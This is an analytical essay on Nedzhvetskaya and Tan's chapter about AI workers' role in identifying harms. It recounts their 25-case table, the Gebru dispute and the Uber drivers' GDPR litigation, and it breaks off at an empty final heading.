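# Nedzhvetskaya and Tan on the Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance

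## What does the chapter argue, and whom does it count as an AI worker?

AI governance is the study of who decides how artificial intelligence is built and used, and under what rules. Its early literature dealt mostly with governments, companies and international bodies. In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan (2024) wrote that scholars had paid comparatively little attention to workers, a group in which they include everyone from machine-learning researchers to food couriers. Many codes of AI ethics did mention workers, as stakeholders with a personal and professional interest in preventing harm. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan examined the workplace because an employee's ability to act on that interest depends on it.

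Nedzhvetskaya and Tan argue that "workers occupy a unique role in identifying and mitigating harms" from AI systems. This thesis is modest because it does not imply that the role is large, that workers get their way, or that they should have the last word. To support it, they examined 25 publicly reported collective actions from 2010 to 2020, built a three-step model of what happens to a harm after someone in a workplace notices it, and sorted workers' demands for a say into three kinds of claim.

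Nedzhvetskaya and Tan posted *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2021) on the preprint server arXiv on 5 August 2021. The University of California's repository dates the handbook version to 19 April 2024, but Nedzhvetskaya and Tan later cited the chapter as a 2022 publication, probably because Oxford University Press (2022) began releasing the handbook's chapters online that year, ahead of print. The difference matters little, since the 2021 preprint already had the same definitions and the same 25 cases. But the later date can make the evidence seem more recent than it is, since it stops in December 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT came out.

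The chapter is number 30 of 49 in the printed *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (Oxford University Press, 2025), in a section on governance "from the ground up". The book's contents list somewhat supports the authors' complaint, since seven chapters cover international politics and this is the only one with workers in its title.

An early version of Collective Action in Tech's *About Us* page describes Nedzhvetskaya as a sociologist who researches technology and labor, and Tan as a former tech worker and union organizer. It lists both among the people who run the project, a volunteer organization that records protests by tech workers and supplied the 25 cases. (The newer *About* page still lists Tan but no longer Nedzhvetskaya.) The project openly aims to build a "counter-power" to the tech and AI industry, so the people who collected the evidence also wanted workers to have more influence.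 This doesn't invalidate the evidence, and Nedzhvetskaya and Tan publish their rules for what counts as an action, but it helps explain why a study of governance starts from protests.

### Harm from a system that works

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan use "harm" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech. They define harms as the "impacts" that people can causally trace to a technology, and they separate these from failures of reliability, where a system breaks or somebody was careless. Harms arise even when the technology works as built, because of what they call normative uncertainty, meaning that people have not settled what counts as safe or fair.

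Ele.me and Meituan, China's two largest food delivery platforms, use dispatch software that, according to its makers, shortens deliveries and gives each company an edge over its competitors. If the software crashed and delayed deliveries, that would be a reliability failure, and the company would want it fixed as much as anyone. Drivers complained instead that the software saved time by putting them in danger. To make a delivery on time, the app might advise them to ride against the traffic on a one-way street. The software was working well by the measure its makers cared about, and testing cannot establish whether a faster delivery is worth the extra danger to the driver.

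Under this definition, identifying a harm means taking a side. A company will accept a report of a crash once it has seen the logs, but someone who reports an unfair pay algorithm is asking the company to accept a standard of fairness. In the abstract, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan write that workers *identify* harms, but in the introduction they write that workers *define* them, which fits the theory better.

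The line between harm and malfunction is hard to maintain, though. A route that sends a rider the wrong way down a one-way street could come from bad map data or be a shortcut that the company tolerates, and the company and the rider have good reason to describe it differently. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan cross the line themselves when they discuss workers' special knowledge of systems, since much of that discussion concerns accidents and buggy code. They drop the restriction in their sequel, *No Simple Fix* (2024), which counts negligence as well as contested norms among the sources of harm and treats the choice between those two labels as a question of power. The broader definition seems more usable, since the parties are often fighting over the label itself.

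### Designers, trainers and the users who fall outside

The chapter defines an AI worker as anyone employed or contracted by an institution that produces or uses AI systems. The institution may be a company, a university or a nonprofit. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan divide these workers into two groups. One group is designers, who design, build or apply an AI technology or the infrastructure around it, and it includes researchers, computer scientists and programmers.

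Trainers are a more mixed group, because workers can qualify in three ways. Some feed data into an existing system. Some supply human labor that a system needs to seem intelligent, such as the contractors on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Others do work that an AI system controls. The chapter's table of cases lists Facebook's content moderators, Instacart's shoppers and Uber's drivers as trainers.

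Nedzhvetskaya and Tan count food couriers as AI workers, under the odd label of "trainer", because an algorithm assigns their jobs, picks their routes and influences their pay, and because each trip produces data that can improve the algorithm. They describe such workers as "reimbursed" for their data, which is a bit of a stretch, since the platform pays for the delivery and gets the data along with it.

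Nedzhvetskaya and Tan exclude somebody typing into a free search engine, though that person's queries also feed a company's models. They explain in a footnote that consumers use a product for their own purposes and get only access to it in return for their data. They grant that this data creates tremendous value, so the value of a person's contribution cannot determine who counts as a worker. The difference is that the courier has a working relationship with the company, which is a sensible criterion for a study of who gets a say inside workplaces. The phrase "employed or contracted" also lets Nedzhvetskaya and Tan avoid the long legal dispute over whether gig workers are employees.

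The sequel, *No Simple Fix*, moves this boundary too. It counts content creators and small business owners who depend on a platform to sell what they make as workers, on the grounds that losing their placement there is tantamount to losing a job. The searcher still doesn't count, but the test has shifted from having a contract towards depending on the platform for a living.

The original chapter's definition of an AI worker covers institutions that produce *or use* AI, but its model of how workplaces handle harm covers only those that *produce* it. A warehouse picker whose employer bought its scheduling software from another company is therefore an AI worker but does not work in an "AI workplace". The sequel also fixes this inconsistency by extending "AI workplace" to any workplace that makes more than incidental use of the technology.

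Critics of the division between designers and trainers include Sareeta Amrute, who wrote in *Of Techno-Ethics and Techno-Affects* (2019) that digital labourers ought "to be counted among the designers of these platforms". If labeled data and corrected outputs shape what a system does as much as its code does, reserving the word "designer" for programmers repeats the ranking that a critical study should question.

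Nedzhvetskaya and Tan agree that trainers' labor matters as much as designers' code, but they keep the two categories because the division reflects real differences in power that would otherwise be harder to see. Employers treat people according to their perceived value on the labor market, and in many workplaces the split between designers and trainers follows existing lines of class, race, gender and nationality. The distinction also helps predict what people will protest about, because trainers are more likely than designers to be harmed by the algorithm themselves.

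This is a reasonable defense of a descriptive tool, but it works only as long as the people whom algorithms manage also have little power. The sequel, *No Simple Fix*, includes Houston schoolteachers who sued over an algorithm that their district used to evaluate them. These teachers have specialized training and are hard to replace, but the 2021 definitions would presumably class them as trainers, along with the couriers. *No Simple Fix* sets the pair of categories aside and records expertise and labor market power as separate variables, which suggests that the older categories combined several things.

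### Why firms employ their own critics

AI ethicists are the third group inside the workplace. They may have the same technical skills as designers, but their job is to study systems for potential harm. They go to different conferences and know different people, often at other companies and universities. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan say they form an "epistemic community", a network of experts with a shared body of experience, separate from that of AI workers. Yet an ethicist on a company's payroll is also an employee, who has to prove useful to the employer and fit in with its norms. The chapter's terminology reflects this double position, since the text contrasts ethicists with AI workers but the table of cases lists them under "worker type".

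Nedzhvetskaya and Tan use the sociology of professions to explain why a company would pay people to find fault with its products. Experts help institutions survive by giving them legitimacy, which strengthens support among staff and outsiders. They are most valuable on contested questions, where an institution needs someone whose judgment other people will accept. AI ethics is contested almost by definition, and its practitioners offer moral judgment as well as technical knowledge.

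By employing its critics, a firm also keeps control over how they apply their expertise to its own operations. Expertise, in this tradition, is a claim to *jurisdiction*, a recognized right to decide a certain kind of question. A company that hires experts and supervises their work keeps much of that right. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan draw a comparison with the company lawyer, who works for the employer but within a legal code that the employer did not write. The comparison depends on a contrast they do not spell out. A lawyer who breaks the code can lose the license to practice, whereas AI ethicists have no such licensing body to cite when a manager tells them to drop a subject. An ethicist whom management overrules has to rely on the means open to other employees, including protest.

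This is theory, and Nedzhvetskaya and Tan offer no interviews with the managers who did the hiring. A company that sincerely wanted fewer harms would also hire and supervise ethicists, so we can't tell the two motives apart from the hiring alone. The argument about control holds even for a well-meaning employer, because it depends on who supervises the ethicist.

### What the trainers add

The chapter had one close predecessor, Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), which surveyed campaigns between 2013 and 2019 and used two frameworks to explain their successes. Belfield's "AI community" included researchers, engineers, faculty, graduate students, campaigners and some other technology workers, with a focus on corporate and academic labs in the United States and Europe.

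In the first, the whole community is an epistemic community, a network whose members share beliefs about how their subject works and what policy should follow. Governments sometimes listen to such networks, as they did to nuclear scientists and strategists on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. These networks are most persuasive when an issue is salient but uncertain, when they have access to decision-makers, and when they get involved before the terms of debate are set. Belfield thought AI researchers met most of these conditions, and credited them with putting autonomous weapons firmly on the international agenda, though they had not won a ban.

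The second framework treats the same people as employees with bargaining power, meaning the ability to harm the other side if no agreement is reached while withstanding one's own losses. This power came mostly from scarcity, which made workers hard to replace. Estimates of the world's AI talent ran from about 22,000 people to 300,000, and specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Few belonged to unions, however, and nondisclosure agreements kept many quiet. Belfield warned that the advantage might not last, because universities were training more people and a larger community might be less cohesive.

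Neither framework applies well to Mechanical Turk contractors, whom Belfield mentions only in passing, as the least powerful workers in a range topped by machine-learning PhDs. Such contractors have no recognized authority in policy debates and are easy to replace. Yet Nedzhvetskaya and Tan found that trainers took part in ten of the 25 actions they collected. Scarcity cannot explain why these trainers thought they were owed a say, so Nedzhvetskaya and Tan asked what grounds workers gave for their demands. Many trainers were suffering the harm themselves, a ground that would be mostly missing from a study of well-paid researchers who object to a weapons contract.

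Counting more people as AI workers also splits up what Belfield treated as a single community. The chapter reserves the label "epistemic community" for the ethicists, puts the researchers among the designers, and adds a large group whose members may never have met an ethicist or a designer. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan offer a theory of what workers claim but not, as Belfield did, of when they win. That omission matters because a courier, for example, can have an excellent claim to a say but no means of enforcing it.

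Later writing on workers and AI has focused on different groups of workers. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) focuses on those who "drive AI innovation", roughly the chapter's designers, and proposes working with them as a complement to formal governance. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026) begins with the millions of people whom AI already manages or monitors, and points to a global union alliance of content moderators. Most of those millions have never labeled an image or written code, but they would still count as AI workers under the third way into the chapter's trainer category.

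## What do the 25 recorded actions show, and what do they miss?

Millions of people fit the chapter's definition of an AI worker, but its evidence about what they do is a table of 25 events, all from the archive of Collective Action in Tech (CAIT). The strength of this evidence depends on how events got into the table.

### How an event got into the archive

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan first searched NexisUni, a database of news articles, for coverage of the computing and information technology industry in which a word for collective action appeared within 25 words of a word for employment. The action words included "protest", "petition", "strike", "union", "open letter" and "lawsuit", along with the much vaguer "discuss". The employment words were "employee", "worker", "contract" and "labor". They did not include words for things people often do alone, like resigning or leaking. They found further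 events through Google Alerts, organizers in the industry and reporters who cover it. The public could also submit events, which Nedzhvetskaya and Tan hoped would bring in smaller companies and more events outside the United States, but these submissions made up only about 5% of the archive.

An event then had to be *collective*, meaning that at least two employees saw themselves as a group with a shared cause, and that the cause mattered to people with no job or financial stake in the company. A dispute over one person's firing could qualify if the group argued that the company was retaliating for an earlier protest. There also had to be *evidence of action*, meaning that the group took its cause to someone outside itself, even if only to other employees. A lawsuit counted if it had class action status or led to further collective action. Nothing that management initiated counted.

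Finally, the participants had to be *tech workers*, either currently or within the past year. This included staff of online retailers and social media companies, academics who study technology, and students preparing to enter the industry. It excluded workers in digital media and video games, though this exclusion seems to have been applied less strictly later. In the published archive, *Collective Action in Tech*, Tan and Nedzhvetskaya (2020) list a new union and a planned walkout at Activision Blizzard, a video game company.

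The archive held over 300 actions from 2010 to 2020, and Nedzhvetskaya and Tan kept the 25 that "directly mention or involve AI". An action could qualify because workers objected to an AI technology, because AI controlled their own work, or because they were fighting over who should govern AI in the workplace.

### A recount of the table

The chapter gives few totals for its table. Here is a recount, row by row:

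| Year | Actions | With an open letter | Other forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1 | 0 | 1 new platform |
| 2014 | 2 | 2 | none |
| 2017 | 1 | 0 | 1 new platform |
| 2018 | 5 | 4 | 1 internal protest |
| 2019 | 7 | 5 | 1 internal protest, 1 group of strikes |
| 2020 | 9 | 8 | 1 lawsuit |
| **Total** | **25** | **19** | **6** |

Of the 25 actions, 21 fall in the last three years of the "decade", and none came before February 2013. The whole archive is also concentrated in recent years. In *Tech Worker Activism Presents Opportunities for Building Worker Power*, Anway cites a report by the project, which found that over 80% of a decade's workplace actions by U.S. tech workers had happened since 2019, with one action in 2012 and nearly 70 in 2021. Some of this could come from the method, since alerts and contacts among organizers catch new events more easily than old ones, but the rise is probably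 real. In *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, Abdalla (2025) searched a different newspaper database for actions at Google and Microsoft, going back to the 1980s, and also found a peak in the late 2010s.

The table lists Google as the institution in seven rows, Amazon in five, Microsoft in four and Facebook in three. Three more rows list only academic institutions, and Instacart, Uber and a group of Chinese delivery platforms have one each. The institution listed is not always the protesters' employer. Four of the Amazon rows are about Mechanical Turk, and the fifth is a letter from outside researchers, so the table has no protest by Amazon's own salaried staff. In other rows the column seems to name the signers' side. For example, a February 2020 letter asking the tech industry not to use AI in ways that worsen the climate crisis is listed under "Academic Institutions".

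The actions range in size from nine engineers at Google to the 5,000 employees who opposed Project Maven, a Pentagon drone contract. The median is 290 among the 21 rows that give a number. These numbers don't all measure the same thing. The 1,000 listed for the Uber lawsuit apparently refers to the dismissals that drivers challenged in court.

The phrase "collective action" covers very different activities in the table. One row records Turkopticon, a site where Mechanical Turk workers could review tasks and the "requesters" who post them. According to Tan and Nedzhvetskaya, a computer scientist and a union official created it. Workers used it to warn each other about bad clients, not to petition Amazon. The 2019 row for China records couriers stopping work over pay and a change in how the platforms calculated distance.

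In a June 2020 letter, some 600 researchers and practitioners tried to stop the publication of a paper called "A Deep Neural Network Model to Predict Criminality Using Image Processing". The signers came from fields including machine learning, law and anthropology. They were objecting to other people's research, and most of them presumably had no working relationship with its authors or publisher. The letter is therefore a rather poor example of workers reporting a harm inside their workplace, though it clearly shows experts opposing an AI system.

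### Biases and slips

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan acknowledge the archive's main biases. They searched only in English and note that a newspaper's location and politics can affect which protests it covers. Of the actions in the archive through 2020, 72% took place in the United States, Canada or online, or 84% with Europe included. Seven American companies (Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, Lyft, Microsoft and Uber) accounted for 58%. The AI table is even more concentrated, with at least one of those seven appearing in 20 of its 25 rows (80%).

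They don't discuss some other problems. The introduction describes the 25 as actions in "the U.S. AI industry", yet the table includes the Chinese strikes, a boycott of a South Korean university and a case that British Uber drivers brought in a Dutch court. The letter from Microsoft employees opposing a bid for JEDI, a huge military cloud computing contract, is dated October 2018 in the main table and March 2019 in a later one. The archive gives 12 October 2018. The discrepancy looks like a simple slip.

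The Chinese row matters more because it counts a year of strikes as one action. The chapter's text cites 45 recorded strikes by food delivery drivers in 2019. If each had its own row, the table would have 69 rows, strikes would make up about 65% of them, and the share with an open letter would drop from 76% to 28%. Not all 45 were about algorithms, so a full split would overcorrect. Still, the impression that AI workers mostly write letters depends heavily on giving a year of strikes the same weight as a single letter.

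The selection of cases also has gaps. In June 2018, Amazon employees wrote to chief executive Jeff Bezos, asking the company to stop selling Rekognition, its facial recognition software, to law enforcement. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) reports 500 signers. The letter meets all the criteria for inclusion because it was a collective appeal to management by current employees about an AI system. Tan and Nedzhvetskaya list it in the archive under 21 June 2018, but the chapter's table omits it, while including a letter that 45 researchers wrote about the same product nine months later.

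The Amazon protest should have been in the table, and it is hard to see a principled reason for leaving it out. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan evidently knew of it, because they quote the JEDI letter's reference to "those who took action at Google, Salesforce, and Amazon". Its omission is also why Amazon's salaried staff are missing from the table.

At least two other entries in the archive arguably belong in the table. In July 2020, workers for the delivery service Shipt went on strike against an algorithmic pay model that reportedly cut their wages by 25 to 50%. The same month, four British Uber drivers sued for access to the company's algorithms. Both disputes were about AI controlling people's work, which is one of the chapter's grounds for inclusion. The table does include a petition for hazard pay for Facebook moderators whom the company had ordered back to the office during the pandemic, though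 its description doesn't mention AI. The petition presumably qualified because moderators count as trainers, but if so, a strike over algorithmic pay should qualify more easily.

### How the 25 compare with the wider archive

Boag and colleagues provide a useful check because they filtered the same archive differently. They took the 139 entries up to 2021 tagged "ethics" and split any that described more than one kind of action, which gave them 150 actions. They then sorted these using the political scientist Gene Sharp's list of 198 methods of nonviolent action. Letters and petitions made up 73, just under half. There were far fewer assemblies (13), protest strikes (11) and alternative institutions such as unions (9). Most of Sharp's methods hardly appeared, and lawsuits didn't fit his scheme at all.

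Letters, then, are the usual form of ethical protest in tech, but they make up more of the AI table (19 of 25) than of this larger sample. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Nedzhvetskaya and Tan kept mixed events whole. The gap is still wide, probably partly because the table includes engineers and academics, who can get a letter into the news more easily than most people can.

Boag and colleagues also found that 49.8% of the archive's white-collar entries had the ethics tag, against 8.6% of its blue-collar entries. The archive also had 1.7 white-collar entries for every blue-collar one. These figures are weak evidence that engineers protest about ethics and couriers about money, because the tag records how somebody classified the event. A courier who strikes because an algorithm has cut the pay for a dangerous route is complaining about fairness and safety, which the chapter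 counts as harms, but an archivist could easily file the strike under pay. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan filtered for AI instead of ethics, which gave them a better chance of catching such cases.

Selecting actions by subject can also leave out what they lead to. A table of AI-related actions would include a letter against a military contract but omit a union drive that grew out of it. Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025), in *Unlikely Organizers*, found that when tech workers took part in social activism at a company, labor activism became more likely there six months to a year later. They argue that the first protest builds solidarity among participants and brings them into conflict with management.

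### Conflicts that never became public

The most serious limitation is that the archive contains only conflicts that reached the news, which better filtering would not fix. Suppose workers at one company report a hundred harms, and managers fix 99 of them, but the last leads to an open letter. At another company, a hundred workers notice harms and 99 keep quiet out of fear, but one joins with colleagues to write an open letter. Each company gets one row, so the table cannot show how often internal reporting works or how often workers say nothing.

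Some of the entries give some idea of how much is missing. About a dozen Facebook moderators had been campaigning inside the company for seven months before the press reported it in May 2019, and without that report the archive would have no entry for the campaign. In June 2020, nine current and former moderators published a message supporting a walkout by Facebook employees. Tan and Nedzhvetskaya quote them as saying that nondisclosure agreements "deter us from speaking openly", and that they could not afford to walk out themselves. Workers in that position are likely to be underrepresented in any archive of public protest.

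The same problem affects a footnote in the chapter, where Nedzhvetskaya and Tan write that managers could in theory identify harms but that the archive has no documented case. The archive is very unlikely to contain one, because its rules exclude actions initiated by management, and a manager who finds a harm can often order a fix without organizing anybody.

The 25 actions also leave out people who acted alone. Abdalla counted both individual and collective acts, and found 153 at Google and Microsoft in newspaper coverage up to March 2025. Of these, 33 (22%) were anonymous leaks or whistleblowing, the same number as petitions and other quiet internal protests. Only about 40% of the 153 overlapped with the CAIT archive. Much of the mismatch comes from the different definitions, but Abdalla also notes that the newspaper database lacked many smaller publications and that some actions are never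 covered. Two news searches can therefore agree on a trend even though both miss the actions that got no coverage.

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan say they used the cases to "inform" a model, and they never estimate how common anything is. A handful of cases is enough to inform a model. Google's own AI ethicists sent the chief executive a list of demands in December 2020, which shows that ethicists sometimes act as workers, however rare that may be. The table can likewise establish that workers make a certain kind of claim, but the number of rows for each claim is little evidence of how common it is among workers generally.

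Nedzhvetskaya and Tan write that AI workers are "more likely" to turn to collective action when other means of influence are missing or have failed. This is plausible, but testing it would require cases in which workers had other means, or had none and still did nothing, and the archive was not designed to collect those.

The archive also cannot show what has changed since. The newest of its 506 actions is from 29 April 2022, seven months before the release of ChatGPT. Tan and Nedzhvetskaya's repository, last updated in March 2023, carries a notice that the database has moved to another system. The Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry for the project, *Collective Action in Tech Archive* (2022), is now labeled "put to rest". Collective Action in Tech is still active, but describes its work as organizing and research, with the archive as its starting point.

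## How does a reported harm become a protest, and why should workers have a say?

A public protest often begins as a complaint that someone tried and failed to settle inside the company. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan built a model of the harm reporting process to explain how this happens. The process involves managers, AI workers and AI ethicists, and has three steps, which they call identification, the governance decision and the response.

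### From complaint to protest

AI workers identify harms during their ordinary work, while ethicists find them through audits and research. Some harms are obvious at once, and others become clear only as people get to know a system. Workers can also object to a harm before it happens, as Microsoft employees did when they opposed a military contract the company had not yet won. Trainers are often the first to notice a problem, because an algorithm runs much of their working day. Conflict can start at this stage if the company denies that any harm has occurred.

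Managers then make the governance decision. They ask whether an existing company framework covers the harm, and they may consult the ethicists, who only advise. The person who reported the harm has no guaranteed part in the discussion. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan expect conflict when admitting a harm would threaten a profitable product, since managers also answer to shareholders. Addressing the harm can also protect profits if ignoring it would badly damage the company's reputation. But ten of the 25 actions were protests against specific corporate contracts, where agreeing with the workers would clearly have cost the company money.

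If everybody agrees, the response is fairly routine. The ethicists diagnose the harm and recommend a treatment, trainers may relabel data or collect it differently, and designers may change the product. But managers may reject the ethicists' diagnosis, dismiss the harm, or reclassify it as another kind of problem. Or they may accept the diagnosis but choose a treatment that workers think is too small. Workers who are still dissatisfied can act alone, for example as whistleblowers, or together.

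Managers seldom need collective action because they can use their own authority. An engineer has to persuade somebody, and is more persuasive when speaking for a group. But Nedzhvetskaya and Tan point out that people who act collectively often face the consequences individually. Amazon, for example, fired Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa after they publicly criticized its environmental practices and its handling of Covid-19.

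The steps overlap more than this sequence suggests. Deciding whether something counts as a harm is already a governance decision, and Nedzhvetskaya and Tan acknowledge that how people identify a harm can determine how managers treat it. The model is probably most useful as a list of the points where a report can fail.

### Timnit Gebru and the two letters

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team, so identifying harms was her job. In 2020 she and several coauthors wrote a paper criticizing large language models, which learn from huge amounts of writing to produce text. Fortune (2020) noted that Google already used such a model in its search engine.

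Managers rejected the paper. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI division, told staff that it "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it left out relevant research, including work on how to reduce the problems it described. Gebru said the review had been opaque and irregular. In the model's terms, Dean came close to reclassifying the harm. He treated the dispute as one about the paper's quality, which managers already had a procedure for judging, though he did not deny in this explanation that language models could do damage. He may have been right about the paper, but managers alone had decided to treat the dispute as a question of quality.

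Gebru then wrote to an internal mailing list, and Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces the message. She told colleagues that writing more documents would tire them out without making anyone listen, and she suggested thinking about pressure from outside the company. Her message is good evidence, in one case at least, that people look for other means after internal ones have failed. According to Silicon UK's *Support Grows For ‘Fired’ Google AI Expert*, she also gave managers conditions for staying and said she would otherwise work on a transition plan. Google refused the conditions and said it accepted her resignation, but her supporters said she had been fired.

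Google employees and outside researchers responded with an open letter, which had 2,695 signers by Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's count. According to WGBH (2020), they called her removal retaliation. They asked the managers responsible to meet the Ethical AI team and explain the rejection, and they also wanted a public explanation and a commitment to academic freedom.

Two weeks after Gebru's removal, her team wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They wanted Google to offer her a more senior job and commit publicly to academic integrity, and they wanted Dean and another manager to apologize. They argued that their research had to be able to challenge the company's "short-term interests and immediate revenue agendas" (quoted in Fortune, 2020). The letter is the only one of the 25 actions that ethicists took by themselves, and they had to protest in writing like other employees.

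The reported demands in both letters concerned Gebru's treatment and the freedom to do research. None involved changing Google's language models. The company's response to Gebru had become the new grievance, largely replacing the harm she had set out to report. A three-step sequence describes her original report well, but it fits this later grievance less well.

### Uber's drivers go to court

Uber's drivers had trouble at the identification step. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan write that individual drivers had complained that an algorithm had unfairly dismissed them, but the company did not recognize these dismissals as harms. In October 2020 drivers sued in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters.

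Nedzhvetskaya and Tan describe this as a class action that presented more than a thousand dismissals, but the court case concerned four drivers. The larger number came from the App Drivers & Couriers Union, which backed the suit and, according to Citi Newsroom, said it had seen well over 1,000 such cases since 2018. The mistake matters a little because of the archive's rule about lawsuits, but the union's involvement still makes the case more than four private complaints.

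The drivers relied on Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Uber said in the BBC's *Uber sued by drivers over ‘automated robo-firing’* that people had manually reviewed each case. The judges therefore had to decide how much those reviewers had actually done.

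At first the drivers lost on this point. In March 2021 an Amsterdam court held that the dismissals were not automated, because two members of Uber's risk team had to agree on each one. It did order Uber to show two of the four drivers the personal data behind the decision, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*. In a separate case, the same court had ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers, but only by default, because Uber had not appeared. Uber said it would contest the order, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*.

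The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the main finding on 4 April 2023. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, it held that Uber had breached Article 22 by dismissing three of the four drivers solely by automated means. Uber had not shown how its reviewers influenced those decisions. The fourth driver had been interviewed in person before losing the account, which convinced the court that a human had taken part. The judges thought the other reviews were little more than "a purely symbolic act", a phrase quoted by Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister on the drivers' side. They also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified withholding all information about the algorithm.

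Enforcing the ruling took another court case. In October 2023 a judge found that Uber had not given two of the drivers the required explanation and owed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply, as the union ADCU reported in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

This was a substantial victory on a narrow question. The judges ruled on how Uber had made its decisions, not on whether the drivers had committed fraud or the company had treated them fairly. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, called the appeal rulings a partial victory for another reason. The court limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions, so a company might avoid explaining an influential algorithm if a person makes the final choice.

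Regulators later reached a similar conclusion about many more decisions. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically suspending or removing drivers between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) specifies that the cases involved suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and that no human took part in the decisions. The fine came from complaints by 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. It was separate from the British drivers' lawsuit. Uber has stopped the practices but has appealed the fine.

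Drivers are now challenging other uses of algorithms. In WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a foundation representing drivers in seven countries alleges that Uber breaks the same article by automatically setting their pay and allocating rides. These everyday decisions affect many more drivers than dismissal does.

### Three grounds for a say

A worker who challenges a manager's decision needs a reason for the manager to listen. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan found three such reasons in their cases.

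*Subjection* is the claim made by people who suffer the harm, like the Ele.me and Meituan drivers whose apps might send them against traffic. They can make this claim without understanding the dispatch software, because they face the danger on the road.

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan also apply subjection to workers who identify with a group that suffers a harm. In June 2020, about 250 Microsoft employees emailed the company asking it to cancel its contract with the Seattle police, and wrote that they had witnessed or been victims of police violence at protests. This example stretches the idea of subjection, because the email described harm by police officers and didn't show that Microsoft's software had harmed the employees.

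*Control over the product of one's labor* is a claim based on having helped to make something. In 2018, Microsoft employees asked the company not to bid for JEDI, the military cloud computing contract, because it would speed up the use of AI in the armed forces and make the military more lethal. They urged other tech employees to "ask how your work will be used". Nedzhvetskaya and Tan cite research on the creative industries and on artisans in southern India to explain how people can identify with what they make strongly enough to feel responsible for its use. The claim is moral rather than legal, since the employer normally owns the product.

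Trainers can feel this responsibility too. One group had to tag photographs of home interiors in which people were naked or changing clothes. They objected on an internal message board that these people might not know about the cameras. They were complaining about other people's privacy and what their own work would help to build.

*Proximate knowledge* is the claim that people who work closely with a system can see things that others miss. The main example is from 1986, when Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility wrote to President Ronald Reagan about "Star Wars", the planned defense against ballistic missiles. Fourteen AT&T employees and thirty computer scientists from elsewhere signed the letter. They argued that the software would be too error-prone to run responsibly, because bugs were inevitable and nobody could fully test a program of that size. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan add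 an industry estimate of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code. At that rate, a program of ten million lines would have 150,000 to 500,000 errors.

The signers also worried about tight coupling, where the parts of a system depend on each other so closely that a fault in one quickly affects the rest. The sociologist Charles Perrow called the resulting disasters "normal accidents", because small mistakes can escalate through such a system even when nobody has done anything extraordinary. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan argue that machine learning systems are prone to these accidents because they rely on tightly coupled feedback loops. No individual understands the whole system, so experts at the top cannot oversee it fully. Workers close to each part may be the only people who can spot a problem early, so Nedzhvetskaya and Tan argue that companies should give them enough freedom to respond to local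 conditions.

This is a good argument for listening to workers, but a weaker one for letting them act on their own. Tight coupling is a reason for coordination as well as for local knowledge, because a worker may notice a fault too late if it can spread in seconds, and an improvised fix in one place can cause trouble in another.

"Star Wars" is also a rather poor example of proximate knowledge. Reagan's system did not exist yet, and most of the signers were outside experts, so they argued mainly from their general knowledge of software. A better example is the set of ethical guidelines that Mechanical Turk workers and academics wrote in 2014 for researchers who hire people through the platform. The workers had done the tasks and knew how requesters treated them.

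### Who makes which claim

The table of 25 actions allows a rough test of this typology. The recount below is grouped by who took part. An action can involve several claims, so the claims total more than 25.

| Participants | Actions | Subjection | Product of labor | Proximate knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers only | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Trainers and designers | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Designers only or mostly | 8 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
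| Ethicists, with or without designers | 7 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| **Total** | **25** | **11** | **15** | **8** |

All ten actions involving trainers include a claim of subjection, compared with only one of the other 15 actions. This fits Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's prediction that trainers are more likely to protest about harm to themselves. It is weaker support than it looks, though, because the definition of a trainer builds in part of the result. One way to qualify as a trainer is to have an AI system control your work.

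In the table, trainers acting alone never claim control over the product, although Nedzhvetskaya and Tan say that both groups may make this claim. Their example of the photographs comes from outside the table and may suggest why the table has no such case. The trainers complained on an internal message board, and a news search would be unlikely to find those complaints.

More surprisingly, designers did not claim proximate knowledge in any of the eight actions they took alone or made up most of, even though they build the systems. This is probably because engineers who oppose a weapons contract usually object to its purpose, so they may not need their knowledge of the technology to make their argument. Seven of the eight proximate knowledge claims appear beside another claim, so workers seem to use special knowledge mainly as support.

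These patterns depend on how Nedzhvetskaya and Tan labeled each action, and their paper does not describe a labeling procedure. Some labels are debatable. In April 2019, a group called Googlers Against Transphobia objected to the appointment of a think tank leader with an anti-LGBT record to Google's AI council. The table lists only a product of labor claim, but employees who identified with the people she had campaigned against also seem to have a claim of subjection. With only 25 cases, relabeling a few would noticeably change the totals.

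### Does a claim give workers authority?

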